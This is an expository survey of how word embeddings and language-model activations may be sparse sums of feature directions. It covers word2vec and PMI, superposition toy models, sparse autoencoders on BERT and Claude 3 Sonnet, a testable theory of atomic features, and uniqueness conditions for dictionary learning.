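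These results are good evidence that an analogy depends on the whole table rather than on a few informative pairs. They are much weaker evidence for dense attributes, because RAND-WALK also implies that PMI is the right quantity to fit, and its explanation of analogies averages over the whole vocabulary, so losing a few entries would make little difference under that model too. The attribute model also does not account for words with several senses, as Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge, and those words are the main reason for believing in atoms.

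### What word2vec learns, and in what order

Levy and Goldberg's result left open which approximation to PMI word2vec reaches with only 200 or 300 numbers per word. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer this for a simplified word2vec. They replace the logistic loss with a polynomial that matches it for small vectors, use one vector per word instead of two, and reweight the word pairs so that all of them count equally. Training then fits the dot products of the word vectors, by least squares, to the table

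$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j)-P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\big(P(i,j)+P(i)P(j)\big)}$$

This is very close to PMI for words that occur together about as often as chance predicts, but it always stays between −2 and 2. "Cherry" and "pie", which occur together 21 times as often as chance predicts, get 1.8, whereas their PMI in natural logarithms is 3.0. A pair that never occurs together gets −2 instead of −∞.

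The limits make a great difference. The table shows accuracy on Google's analogies for 200-dimensional vectors, all from the same 2 billion words of Wikipedia:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| leading eigenvectors of $M^\star$ | 66.3% |
| least-squares fit to PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| least-squares fit to PMI | 8.4% |

A direct fit to PMI fails because the huge negative values of pairs that almost never occur together dominate the fit. Korchinski and colleagues prevent this by adding 0.01 to each ratio, so that no logarithm falls below −4.6.

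If the vectors start out very small, training learns the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ one at a time, beginning with the largest eigenvalue. Apart from a logarithmic factor, an eigenvector with half the eigenvalue takes twice as long to learn. The process ends when training has learned as many eigenvectors as the embedding has dimensions, so a 200-dimensional embedding contains the top 200. Part of this derivation isn't fully rigorous, but simulations agree with it well, and real word2vec learns in a similar, slightly less orderly way.

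The first three directions correspond to biography (with first names and surnames as the nearest words), government and geography, which are all common topics on Wikipedia. Another early direction corresponds to warfare. The hundredth is hard to interpret, with "il, northern, di, worker, laid" among its nearest words. The directions are perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than there are dimensions, which is far fewer than the 2,000 atoms of discourse.

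The eigenvectors don't match the attributes one to one either. The shared difference between forms such as "went" and "going" combines a handful of eigenvectors, many of them related to history or change over time. As the embedding gains dimensions, it first captures more of this difference and then mostly adds noise. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' claim that low dimension helps with analogies, though Karkada and colleagues need no assumption about how hidden word vectors are distributed. Their theory explains how co-occurrence rates produce the embedding's geometry, but takes the rates as given.

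### Why the months form a circle

For some groups of words, co-occurrence rates follow a simple pattern. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. For example, "January" and "March" have about the same PMI as "June" and "August".

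The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are waves. One pair, a cosine and a sine, goes through a single cycle in a year, the next pair goes through two, and so on. If co-occurrence declines smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The two main coordinates of month $t$ are therefore proportional to

$$\cos(2\pi t/12), \qquad \sin(2\pi t/12)$$

and these place the twelve months in order around a circle. The faster waves add ripples in other dimensions. If the excess co-occurrence falls by a factor of $e$ every three months, the second pair of waves has about a third of the variance of the first, and the third pair less than a fifth. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and the US states form a rough map. The same shapes appear in the internal vectors of large language models.

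Karkada and colleagues deleted all month-with-month entries from a Wikipedia co-occurrence table of 25,000 words, and 1,000-dimensional vectors still put the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". Time of year is thus a latent variable behind a large part of the table, and erasing 144 entries barely changes its eigenvectors. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it.

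Time of year is a real hidden cause in this account, but no single direction represents it. The cosine and sine have the same eigenvalue, so an axis from January to July is no more basic than one from April to October. The data determine a plane, and any choice of axes within it is arbitrary.

### Correlated words that reconstruct each other

The true features behind ordinary word vectors are unknown. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, avoid this problem by using the words themselves as the features. They represent each chunk of Wikipedia text as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which words it contains, ignoring order and leaving out very common words such as "the". An autoencoder compresses the list $x$ to $m$ numbers, with $m$ far below 10,000, and tries to rebuild it. This is superposition, the storage of more features than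 there are dimensions. Each word has one vector $w_i$, and the reconstruction for that word is

$$\hat{x}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum over the other words is interference, which the usual account of superposition treats as noise. The network keeps it small by making the vectors nearly perpendicular, and a negative bias $b_i$ and the ReLU remove what is left.

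Interference can also help if the words are correlated. Suppose two words always appear together, and the autoencoder gives both the same vector, with a squared length of ½. Each word then contributes ½ to its own reconstruction and ½ to the other's, so both come out as 1. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 would also reconstruct both words as 1, but they would use two dimensions instead of one and have twice the total squared length. But with the shared vector, a text containing only one of the words would give ½ for both.

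Principal components analysis applies this idea to the whole vocabulary. Its best compression to $m$ dimensions has a total squared length of $m$, whereas storing every word separately and filtering out the noise has a total close to the number of words. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing, as does a small $m$.

The trained autoencoders use both methods at once. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly separate directions, and the autoencoder barely reconstructs any of them when it is the only word in the input. In real texts, though, the autoencoder explains more than half of the variation in whether they appear. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the texts that contained it. When related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU usually keep the autoencoder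 from wrongly reconstructing it.

"Christmas" on its own contributes only 0.2 towards its target output of 1, and "December" and "day" add to this. The months again form a circle, and "Christmas" lies on the side of the months it occurs with. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. Prieto and colleagues also find the circle when they apply principal components analysis to the months in the raw data, so the autoencoder's circle comes from the correlations between words. A linear decoder can recover the months from the compressed vector with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

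### When the shared structure disappears

Prieto and colleagues show the change most clearly with 12 artificial features that are correlated in a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranges the features in a circle, much as principal component analysis would. With six to ten dimensions, it arranges them in opposite pairs. The two features in a pair share a line, and when only one is active, the other's output falls below zero, where the ReLU removes the error. Six lines are enough for 12 features, which is presumably why the change comes at six dimensions. With 12 dimensions, each feature has its own perpendicular direction, and the vectors show no trace of the circle, although the correlations in the data have not changed.

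In real text, the change comes at different points for different words. Clusters of related words, such as sports terms or names, are distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but weight decay restores them. As the number of dimensions grows, the months become nearly perpendicular while the rarer Roman numerals are still in order. With a threshold of 0.5 for $R^2$, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words in one autoencoder with 800 dimensions, and 4,073 others needed a non-linear one. The 522 may not all rely on related words, though, because a linear decoder can also recover a word that has a direction almost to itself.

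A circle or a map can form without correlations, so the shape alone doesn't show where it came from. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to tell which of two US cities lies further north, south, east or west, using data in which no cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, because coordinates are useful for the task.

The features in the text experiments are sparse by construction, since each chunk contains only a small part of the vocabulary, and every word has exactly one direction. Clusters and circles are therefore compatible with sparse features but don't require them. They also don't show that a model has stored each feature well, because a word's vector can lie near those of related words even when the model can barely reconstruct whether the word was in the text. Words whose $R^2$ was below 0.3 still formed sensible clusters. In the autoencoder with 200 dimensions,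 the science words split into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the model could only partially reconstruct many of them.

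## The same sparse model applied to language-model activations

GloVe and word2vec give "left" the same vector whatever it means in a sentence. A modern language model also starts with a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), but then passes it through layers that each add to it based on the surrounding text. After a few layers, "left" has different vectors in "she left the room" and "his left hand". Researchers call these internal vectors activations.

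Since 2021, several groups have proposed that activations are also sparse sums of directions from a large dictionary. The equation is the same as for word vectors, but it needs a different argument, because the original argument relied on each word having a single vector.

### Sparse coding on BERT

The most direct link to the word-vector papers is the work of Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. Bruno Olshausen, who helped invent sparse coding, is one of the co-authors. They cite Arora and colleagues for the claim that a word vector is a sparse combination of elementary meanings, and give this example:

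$$\text{apple} = 0.09\,\text{dessert} + 0.11\,\text{organism} + 0.16\,\text{fruit} + 0.22\,\text{mobile\&IT} + 0.42\,\text{other}$$

They then propose the same sparse model for the activations of BERT, which has 12 layers, with no negative weights allowed. They use one dictionary for all the layers. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so a direction that appears in an early layer should still be present in later ones. An iterative solver finds the sparse code for each vector, as in classical sparse coding.

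One of the atoms responds to "left". At layer 0, its strongest examples include a man who left his family, a party's left wing and someone's left hand. By layer 4, all of them use "left" as a form of "leave". Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, where every word is hand-labeled with its part of speech. Using only the atom's weight at layer 4, they could tell the verb "left" from its other uses with an F1 score of 96.5. A version of BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging scored 96.3, and an older tagger 94.1. The comparison favors the atom because the taggers have to handle every word and this classifier handles only one, but sparse coding found the atom without any labels.

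Other atoms are most active in higher layers. One responds to runs of adjectives, as in "charming, audacious, and timely", and another to unit conversions such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". A fixed word vector couldn't encode these patterns, because they depend on several words in the passage.

### A different kind of sum

In the theorem about word senses, the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum because it averages over every use of the word. An activation comes from a single use, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Consistent with this, Yun and colleagues found that at layer 0 the atom's average weight was the same for "left" as a verb as for its other uses. The weights differed only after BERT had taken in the context.

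In this model, an activation is a weighted sum of directions for properties that a token has at the same time, such as being a verb, being in the past tense, and appearing in a passage about a strike. Each weight represents how strongly the property is present, not how often the word has a particular sense. A sparse code is still plausible because most properties don't apply to most tokens, but no model of how people write text implies it.

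The support here comes from arguments about how networks compute rather than from a theorem. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can read it in one step with a weighted sum. They also cite word-vector arithmetic with "king" and "queen" as evidence that networks represent features as directions. The arithmetic is fair evidence for directions but not for sparsity, because the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues produces the same arithmetic from completely dense codes.

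### Toy models of superposition

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic and Harvard, started from the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They suspected that networks store more features than they have neurons. The original version of their paper, from September 2022, traces this idea to earlier work on neurons and doesn't credit the work on word senses. In a revised web version, they call Arora and colleagues' paper the earliest reference to superposition in neural networks that they know of, and thank two people for pointing them to related work they had missed. They therefore seem to have arrived at the same model largely on their own, which is mildly encouraging for the model.

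Their experiments use the same kind of autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues later trained on Wikipedia, but on synthetic data. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The reconstruction formula is also the same. It assigns one direction to each feature and uses a bias and a ReLU to remove interference. The loss weights errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

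With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how often they are zero. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and does not store the rest. If each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

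The pentagon shows both how superposition works and how it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.31), and the others are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.81). If every direction has a squared length of 1.45 and every output has a bias of −0.45, a single fully active feature gives an output of $1.45 - 0.45 = 1$. Its two neighbours receive $1.45 \times 0.31 = 0.45$, which the bias cancels, and the ReLU sets the other two outputs to zero because they are negative, so the reconstruction is perfect. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both fully active, each pushes the other's output below zero, and the inactive feature between them gets $2 \times 0.45 - 0.45 = 0.45$, so the network outputs only the inactive feature.

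Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if such collisions are rare. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, and each is active with probability $p$. The network can store one of them perfectly and always output the average value for the other, with an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it can store them in opposite directions, which causes errors only if both are active and costs $p^2/3$. The second option is better whenever $p$ is below $4/7$, and at $p = 0.1$ its error is about a ninth of the first's. Because the two error curves cross, the best arrangement changes abruptly, and Elhage and colleagues saw the same abruptness in trained networks. (A third arrangement, with both features in nearly the same direction, can win when the features are dense, as Tom McGrath of DeepMind noted in a comment published with the paper.)

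The number of features that can fit is also limited. Elhage and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from a few measurements, to show that accurate reconstruction requires the number of dimensions to grow at least in proportion to $n(1-S)\log\frac{1}{1-S}$, where $n$ is the number of features and $1-S$ is the probability that each feature is active. The limit on $n$ is therefore proportional to the number of dimensions, and it rises with sparsity. It is nearly seven times as high when each feature is active 0.1% of the time as when each is active 1% of the time.

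Features that don't fit may be missing from the activations entirely. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes similar networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency. Nearly every feature's direction had a length close to either 1 or 0, and more frequent features tended to have longer directions. If a language model behaves the same way, some rare concepts aren't represented in its activations, so no dictionary method could find them there.

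These experiments prove that networks can use superposition when the data consist of sparse features, but not that real language models do. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what generalises. Their main evidence from real networks is that many neurons respond to unrelated things. In the image model InceptionV1, such neurons are more common in later layers, where features presumably occur less often.

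That evidence was weaker than it looked. A year later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gave an example in which a neuron responds to unrelated things without any superposition. Suppose four features are equally common, each predicts a different next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, or 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Training for next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. This was one reason the group gave up trying to train language models without such neurons.

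### From toy models to sparse autoencoders

The alternative was to take an ordinary model and look for its feature directions afterwards. Elhage and colleagues recognised this as a very large sparse coding problem. For a large model, they imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, tried simple sparse autoencoders. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the revised paper, they report recovering the true directions almost exactly from artificial data. The results on a small language model were inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or undertrained.

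In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, including Sharkey, got sparse autoencoders to work on real language-model activations. They built on Sharkey's experiments, compared their approach to Yun and colleagues', and took the mathematical problem from Olshausen and Field. They assumed that every activation is a sparse combination of unknown "ground truth" features of the network, the same assumption Arora and colleagues made about word vectors, with tokens in place of words.

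They trained SAEs on two small models, whose activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to try to predict where the feature would be active. In the early layers, the SAE features scored well above principal components, independent components, random directions and the original axes. By layer 4, they were only about as good as independent components, and in the last layer they offered little improvement.

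Cunningham and colleagues also edited the activations and observed how the model's output changed, a test that has no equivalent for word vectors. They gave the model sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which are completed by a name from earlier in the text, and swapped in feature values from a sentence with a different name. Changing the answer by a given amount took fewer SAE features than principal components. This shows that the features affect the model's behaviour, which a list of top words can't show. But a blend of two true features could pass the same test if the model usually uses them together.

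Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activity of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They trained on 8 billion activations, while Arora and colleagues had 68,430 word vectors. The 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken's group studied most closely had about 2 million activations per feature, compared with 34 word vectors per atom of discourse. This makes a feature much less likely to reflect a chance pattern in the sample, although many of the activations are near-repeats of each other.

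The team tried several classical sparse coding methods before settling on the one-step encoder. They chose it because it was faster and because they worried that an iterative solver might be "too strong" and find features that the language model itself can't read. Finding the sparsest code exactly is a very hard computational problem, and the layers of a language model don't solve it. An SAE's encoder, a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, is about as powerful as one of those layers.

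This argument is sensible, but it changes the goal from recovering the directions that generated the data, as with word vectors, to finding the directions that the model can use. Under this new goal, using a stronger solver that recovered more of the generating directions would be a mistake. Bricken and colleagues say they are "agnostic" about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They note that similar features appear in different models, which suggests to them that the features are more than an accident of one model.

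Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They assume both the linear representation hypothesis and superposition. Many of the features were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text, and others responded to the same idea in several languages. Changing a feature's value could also steer what Sonnet wrote. Random directions seem unlikely to have this effect, but a mixture of related features might.

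In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary never switched on, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1, 2.7 and 11.7 million working features. The team expected better training to reduce the number of inactive features, so we can't infer from these counts how many features Sonnet has.

### How sparse are activations?

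The case for recovery depends on the activations really being sparse, which is hard to measure. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest dictionary, the average working feature was therefore active about once in 39,000 tokens. But the training penalty lowers the number of active features, and a stronger penalty would have lowered it further. Olshausen and Field had already shown, using random basis functions, that codes can look sparse even when the directions are meaningless.

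The codes' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could have a different structure. Recovery depends on how the number of active features compares with the number of dimensions, but we can't compare 300 active features with Sonnet's dimensions because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size.

There is better evidence that individual features are rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King, and that language models know about people whose names probably come up less than once in a million tokens. But rare features don't guarantee that only a few are active on each token. If a model had a billion features that were each active once in a million tokens, an average token would still have 1,000 active features. Elhage and colleagues list estimating feature sparsity in real models as an open problem,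 and Bricken and colleagues rely on a few known examples that are "suggestive" of high sparsity.

### What next-token prediction could recover

Separate theoretical work concerns whether training itself leads a language model to represent the hidden causes of text. The last step of a typical language model uses the same formula as RAND-WALK, with an output vector $u_w$ for each token $w$ in place of the word vector. The final activation $h(x)$ for a text $x$ corresponds to the discourse vector, but the model computes $h(x)$ from the text, while the discourse vector drifts at random.

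The predictions therefore nearly determine the activations. The log of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $\langle h(x), u_w - u_{w'}\rangle$, which is linear in $h(x)$. If two models with the same number of dimensions make identical predictions, and their output vectors point in enough different directions, then a single invertible matrix maps one model's activations to the other's.

In *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), Liu and colleagues assume that hidden, discrete concepts produce the text. They show that, under certain conditions, next-token prediction leads to activations that approximate a linear transformation of the concepts' log probabilities given the text. *From Superposition to Sparse Codes* (2025), by Klindt and colleagues, uses a similar result about classifiers to argue for sparse coding. Training recovers the hidden variables up to a linear transformation, and sparse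 coding can then separate them.

These results give the linear representation hypothesis a firmer basis than word arithmetic does. But they hold only up to a linear transformation, the same freedom that makes the coordinates of word2vec and GloVe arbitrary, so picking out individual features still depends on sparsity, which remains an assumption. Liu and colleagues' result doesn't make sparsity more likely, since the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, not zero. The formula shared with RAND-WALK also applies only to the final layer, while Templeton and colleagues studied the middle of the model.

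### The atomic theory

The strongest current case that the features are real comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They turn the linear representation hypothesis into a precise postulate and derive predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The postulate is that every text $x$ has a representation

$$f(x) = A z(x)$$

where $A$ has $M$ atoms as its columns, and $z(x)$ is a code with no negative weights and at most $K$ non-zero ones. The equation must hold exactly for every text. The atoms also have to satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which means that no combination of up to $2K$ of them may come close to cancelling out. Two different codes then can't give the same vector, because their difference would be a combination of at most $2K$ atoms that cancels completely.

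Peng and colleagues' first theorem is that this dictionary is the only efficient one. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared dictionaries with the same size and the same limit on code length, while this theorem lets both vary. No other dictionary that describes every text exactly can have shorter codes, and a dictionary with fewer atoms needs codes at least twice as long for some texts.

They explain the idea with everyday words. Suppose you often see a tree beside a sidewalk, and you replace the word "tree" with "sidewalktree". You save a word whenever you see both, but to describe a tree on its own, you now need two words, "sidewalktree" and a new word for "no sidewalk". The proof generalizes this by linking each true atom to the atoms that a rival dictionary needs to rebuild it. If the rival's codes are less than twice as long, every group of true atoms needs at least as many rival atoms,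 so the rival dictionary can't be smaller.

The theorem also requires the texts to be "rich", meaning that every set of $K$ atoms must occur together in varied proportions. This is a very strong condition, because with 131,072 atoms and 128 per text, there are about $10^{439}$ such sets, and many of them make no sense. For example, a text can't be about John Coltrane without being about music, so a set that contains the Coltrane atom but not the music atom never occurs.

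### Small dictionaries and common atoms

If $M$ is in the millions, any dictionary that researchers can train may be too small. The theory's main result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. A dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries should recover more of them. More precisely, let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers the atom if

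$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. The dictionary must use the right $K$ and have a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible.

The proof works with groups of atoms. If a dictionary reconstructs the vectors built from some set of $K$ atoms well, then some $K$ of its own atoms must span nearly the same space. Two such spaces that have only one true atom in common intersect in a line, and that line gives the atom's direction. The condition on the data here is milder than richness, but it still requires that each atom sometimes appear without any given other. A further theorem covers hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "jazz" always comes with a general one such as "music". In that case the dictionary recovers when each feature is active, but the directions aren't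 fully determined. (AI completed the proofs, and the proof checker Lean has verified them.)

The guarantee covers few atoms. If the frequencies fall as the inverse square of an atom's rank, a dictionary of size $m$ is guaranteed to recover about $\sqrt{m}$ atoms, up to a constant factor, or about 64 for a dictionary of 4,096. If they fall as slowly as word frequencies do, roughly in inverse proportion to rank, the result guarantees almost nothing. Dictionaries did much better than this in the team's simulations.

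Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Many features of a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and the specific ones beneath them.

Other researchers had found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features vary with the random seed and tend to split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, so none of these could be relied on.

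### How the predictions fared

The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings of 90 million texts. The embeddings came from Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search and comparison.

About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a counterpart in each of the five larger dictionaries (72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron). A counterpart is a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7, and no two features could share one. Matching features by when they are active, with a correlation of at least 0.7, gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. The cosine matches are impressive because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. Similarly, about two thirds of the atoms of discourse recurred between runs, at a stricter threshold of 0.85.

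A cosine of 0.7 is still a loose match, because it means that the two directions share only half their squared length. One of the team's own examples, which involves words starting with "a", shows the problem. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activate the feature closest to "starts with a":

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
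| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" detect most of the words that the general feature would otherwise detect. But the general feature has almost the same direction as in the largest dictionary, so the two versions would easily pass a cosine similarity test. Two features can therefore match in direction and still differ on most of the words they are supposed to detect.

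Peng and colleagues explain the dip by comparing features in small dictionaries to molecules made of simpler atoms. With few features, an SAE learns one direction for the whole family. With more, it learns blends such as "a" plus "ab", which describe a word with one weight instead of two. With enough, it learns the atoms themselves. They suggest the same thing happened in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature include Alcatraz and the Presidio. These might be blends that share a San Francisco atom, which would mean that Templeton and colleagues' sparsity penalty was too strong. The idea is plausible, but the team broke the blends down using the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, and those could be blends too.

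The dip may have a simpler main cause, overly short codes. Larger dictionaries had longer codes, with 32 active features at size 4,096 and 128 at size 131,072. When the team gave the small dictionaries 128 active features as well, the dip disappeared. The return of the general feature is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of dictionary size than it first seems. The broader prediction had more support, since dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features did best at every level of three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and biological species).

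To test the prediction about different texts, the team trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across pairs of collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components, and usually almost none. But principal components are too easy a baseline to beat, because when two have similar variance, a small change in the data can rotate both, even if the underlying structure is the same. Independent components would have been a fairer comparison, since many of them match even between languages.

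Agreement between the two models was lower. Of the 131,072 features in each model's largest dictionary, about 11,000 (8%) matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5. The matches include specific topics, such as trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. Peng and colleagues hope that different models share atoms, though the theory doesn't require it, and so far most features at this dictionary size don't match.

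All of these tests use one vector per text, so they don't directly support claims about the activations that Bricken, Cunningham and Templeton studied. A vector that summarises a passage is closer to Arora and colleagues' discourse vector than to the state of a language model partway through a sentence. It may well be easier to break into topics, because it doesn't have to encode grammar or the information needed to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues describe activations inside language models as the natural next test.

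## When a sparse decomposition is unique

The work on atoms of discourse and Peng and colleagues' atomic theory both depend on the data fitting only one dictionary and one set of codes. This can fail even in two dimensions. Take three atoms of length 1, $a$, $b$ and $c$, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Since $a + c$ is exactly $b$,

$$a + b = 2a + c$$

and this vector has two codes with two atoms each. The weights of $a + b$ have the smaller sum, but $2a + c$ could just as well be the code that produced the vector.

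Real dictionaries may contain similar triples. For example, Arora and colleagues report a biochemistry atom that roughly combines biology and chemistry. If a dictionary has an atom for each of the three, a word that is mostly biology with some chemistry will have much the same vector as a word that is part biology and part biochemistry.

### Guarantees for a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that can sum to zero with nonzero weights. In the example, $a - b + c = 0$ and no two atoms are parallel, so the spark is 3. If the spark is above $2k$, every code with at most $k$ atoms is unique, because subtracting two different codes for the same vector would give a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that sums to zero. The three atoms in the plane meet this condition for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$.

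In $d$ dimensions any $d+1$ vectors are dependent, so the spark is at most $d+1$. Atoms drawn at random reach this maximum with probability one. In 300 dimensions the maximum is 301, which is enough to guarantee uniqueness for codes of up to 150 atoms. But computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The spark also depends only on exact cancellation. Ten atoms that nearly cancel do not lower it, although a tiny error in the vector could then change the code completely.

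Coherence, the largest absolute cosine $\mu$ between two atoms, is much easier to compute. Take any $2k$ atoms and write their cosines with each other in a square table, with 1s on the diagonal. If $(2k-1)\mu$ is below 1, the other entries in each row add up to less than 1. Such a matrix is always invertible, so the atoms are independent. The guarantee is therefore

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

(Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the condition as $\mu(k-1) < 1$, which is too weak. The three atoms in the plane have a coherence of 0.5, so they satisfy it for $k = 2$ and still allow two codes.)

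Low coherence also makes the code easy to find. In general, finding the sparsest code is NP-hard even with a known dictionary. But if $k$ is at most $1/(2\mu)$, then basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of the absolute weights, returns the true code. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, use this result as the benchmark for their own work. (Sanjeev Arora went on to lead the research on word senses.)

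Coherence is pessimistic because it treats every pair of atoms as if it were the worst pair. The restricted isometry property (RIP) considers whole groups of atoms instead. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most $2k$ non-zero weights, where $D$ is the dictionary. If $\delta$ is below 1, no such code can cancel, so codes with $k$ atoms are unique. The lower half of the condition is enough for this, which is why Peng and colleagues assume only that half.

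RIP also implies that if two codes each reconstruct a noisy vector with an error of at most $\epsilon$, they differ by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. With a stricter limit on $\delta$, basis pursuit also finds the code. Random atoms satisfy RIP once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k\log(m/k)$, where $m$ is the number of atoms. For five atoms out of 2,000, $k\log(m/k)$ is only about 30. As with the spark, nobody knows an efficient way to check RIP for a particular dictionary.

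### What an unknown dictionary requires

Learning the dictionary along with the codes is harder. In the plane, data built from two atoms at a time give no information about the atoms, because any two directions that aren't parallel can rebuild every vector. If each vector uses only one of three atoms, the data lie on three lines, and one sample from each line is enough to identify the dictionary.

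When each code uses more than one atom, vectors with the same support lie in a subspace instead of on a line. In three dimensions, for example, vectors built from atoms $a$ and $b$ lie in one plane, and vectors built from $a$ and $c$ lie in another. The planes intersect along the direction of $a$. Recovering the atoms therefore requires enough samples per support to determine each subspace, and enough different supports to separate the atoms within it.

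Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turn this into a theorem. If the true dictionary has a spark above $2k$ and the data include $k+1$ random samples from every possible support, then with probability one only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its atoms. A rival dictionary of the same size doesn't have to satisfy any conditions of its own. But the number of possible supports, $\binom{m}{k}$, grows extremely fast. (Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem likewise requires every support.)

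*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that far fewer supports are enough. It requires only that the supports containing a given atom have no other atom in common, and that every atom belong to the same number of supports. For example, if the atoms are arranged in a ring, the $m$ supports made of $k$ neighbouring atoms meet both conditions.

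Their theorem also allows for noise below a threshold, and the error in the recovered atoms is then at most proportional to the noise. It also covers a wrong guess about the size of the dictionary. For example, if 2,000 true atoms occur in runs of five and someone fits 2,100 atoms, at least 1,600 of the true ones must be among them.

The true dictionary can be recoverable even if its spark is not above $2k$. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions: the coordinate axes $e_1, \dots, e_5$ and the vector $v = e_1 + e_3 + e_5$. The vector $v - e_5 = e_1 + e_3$ has two codes with two atoms each. But if every data point is a combination of neighbouring atoms in a ring, $e_1$ and $e_3$ never occur as a pair, and the dictionary is still recoverable.

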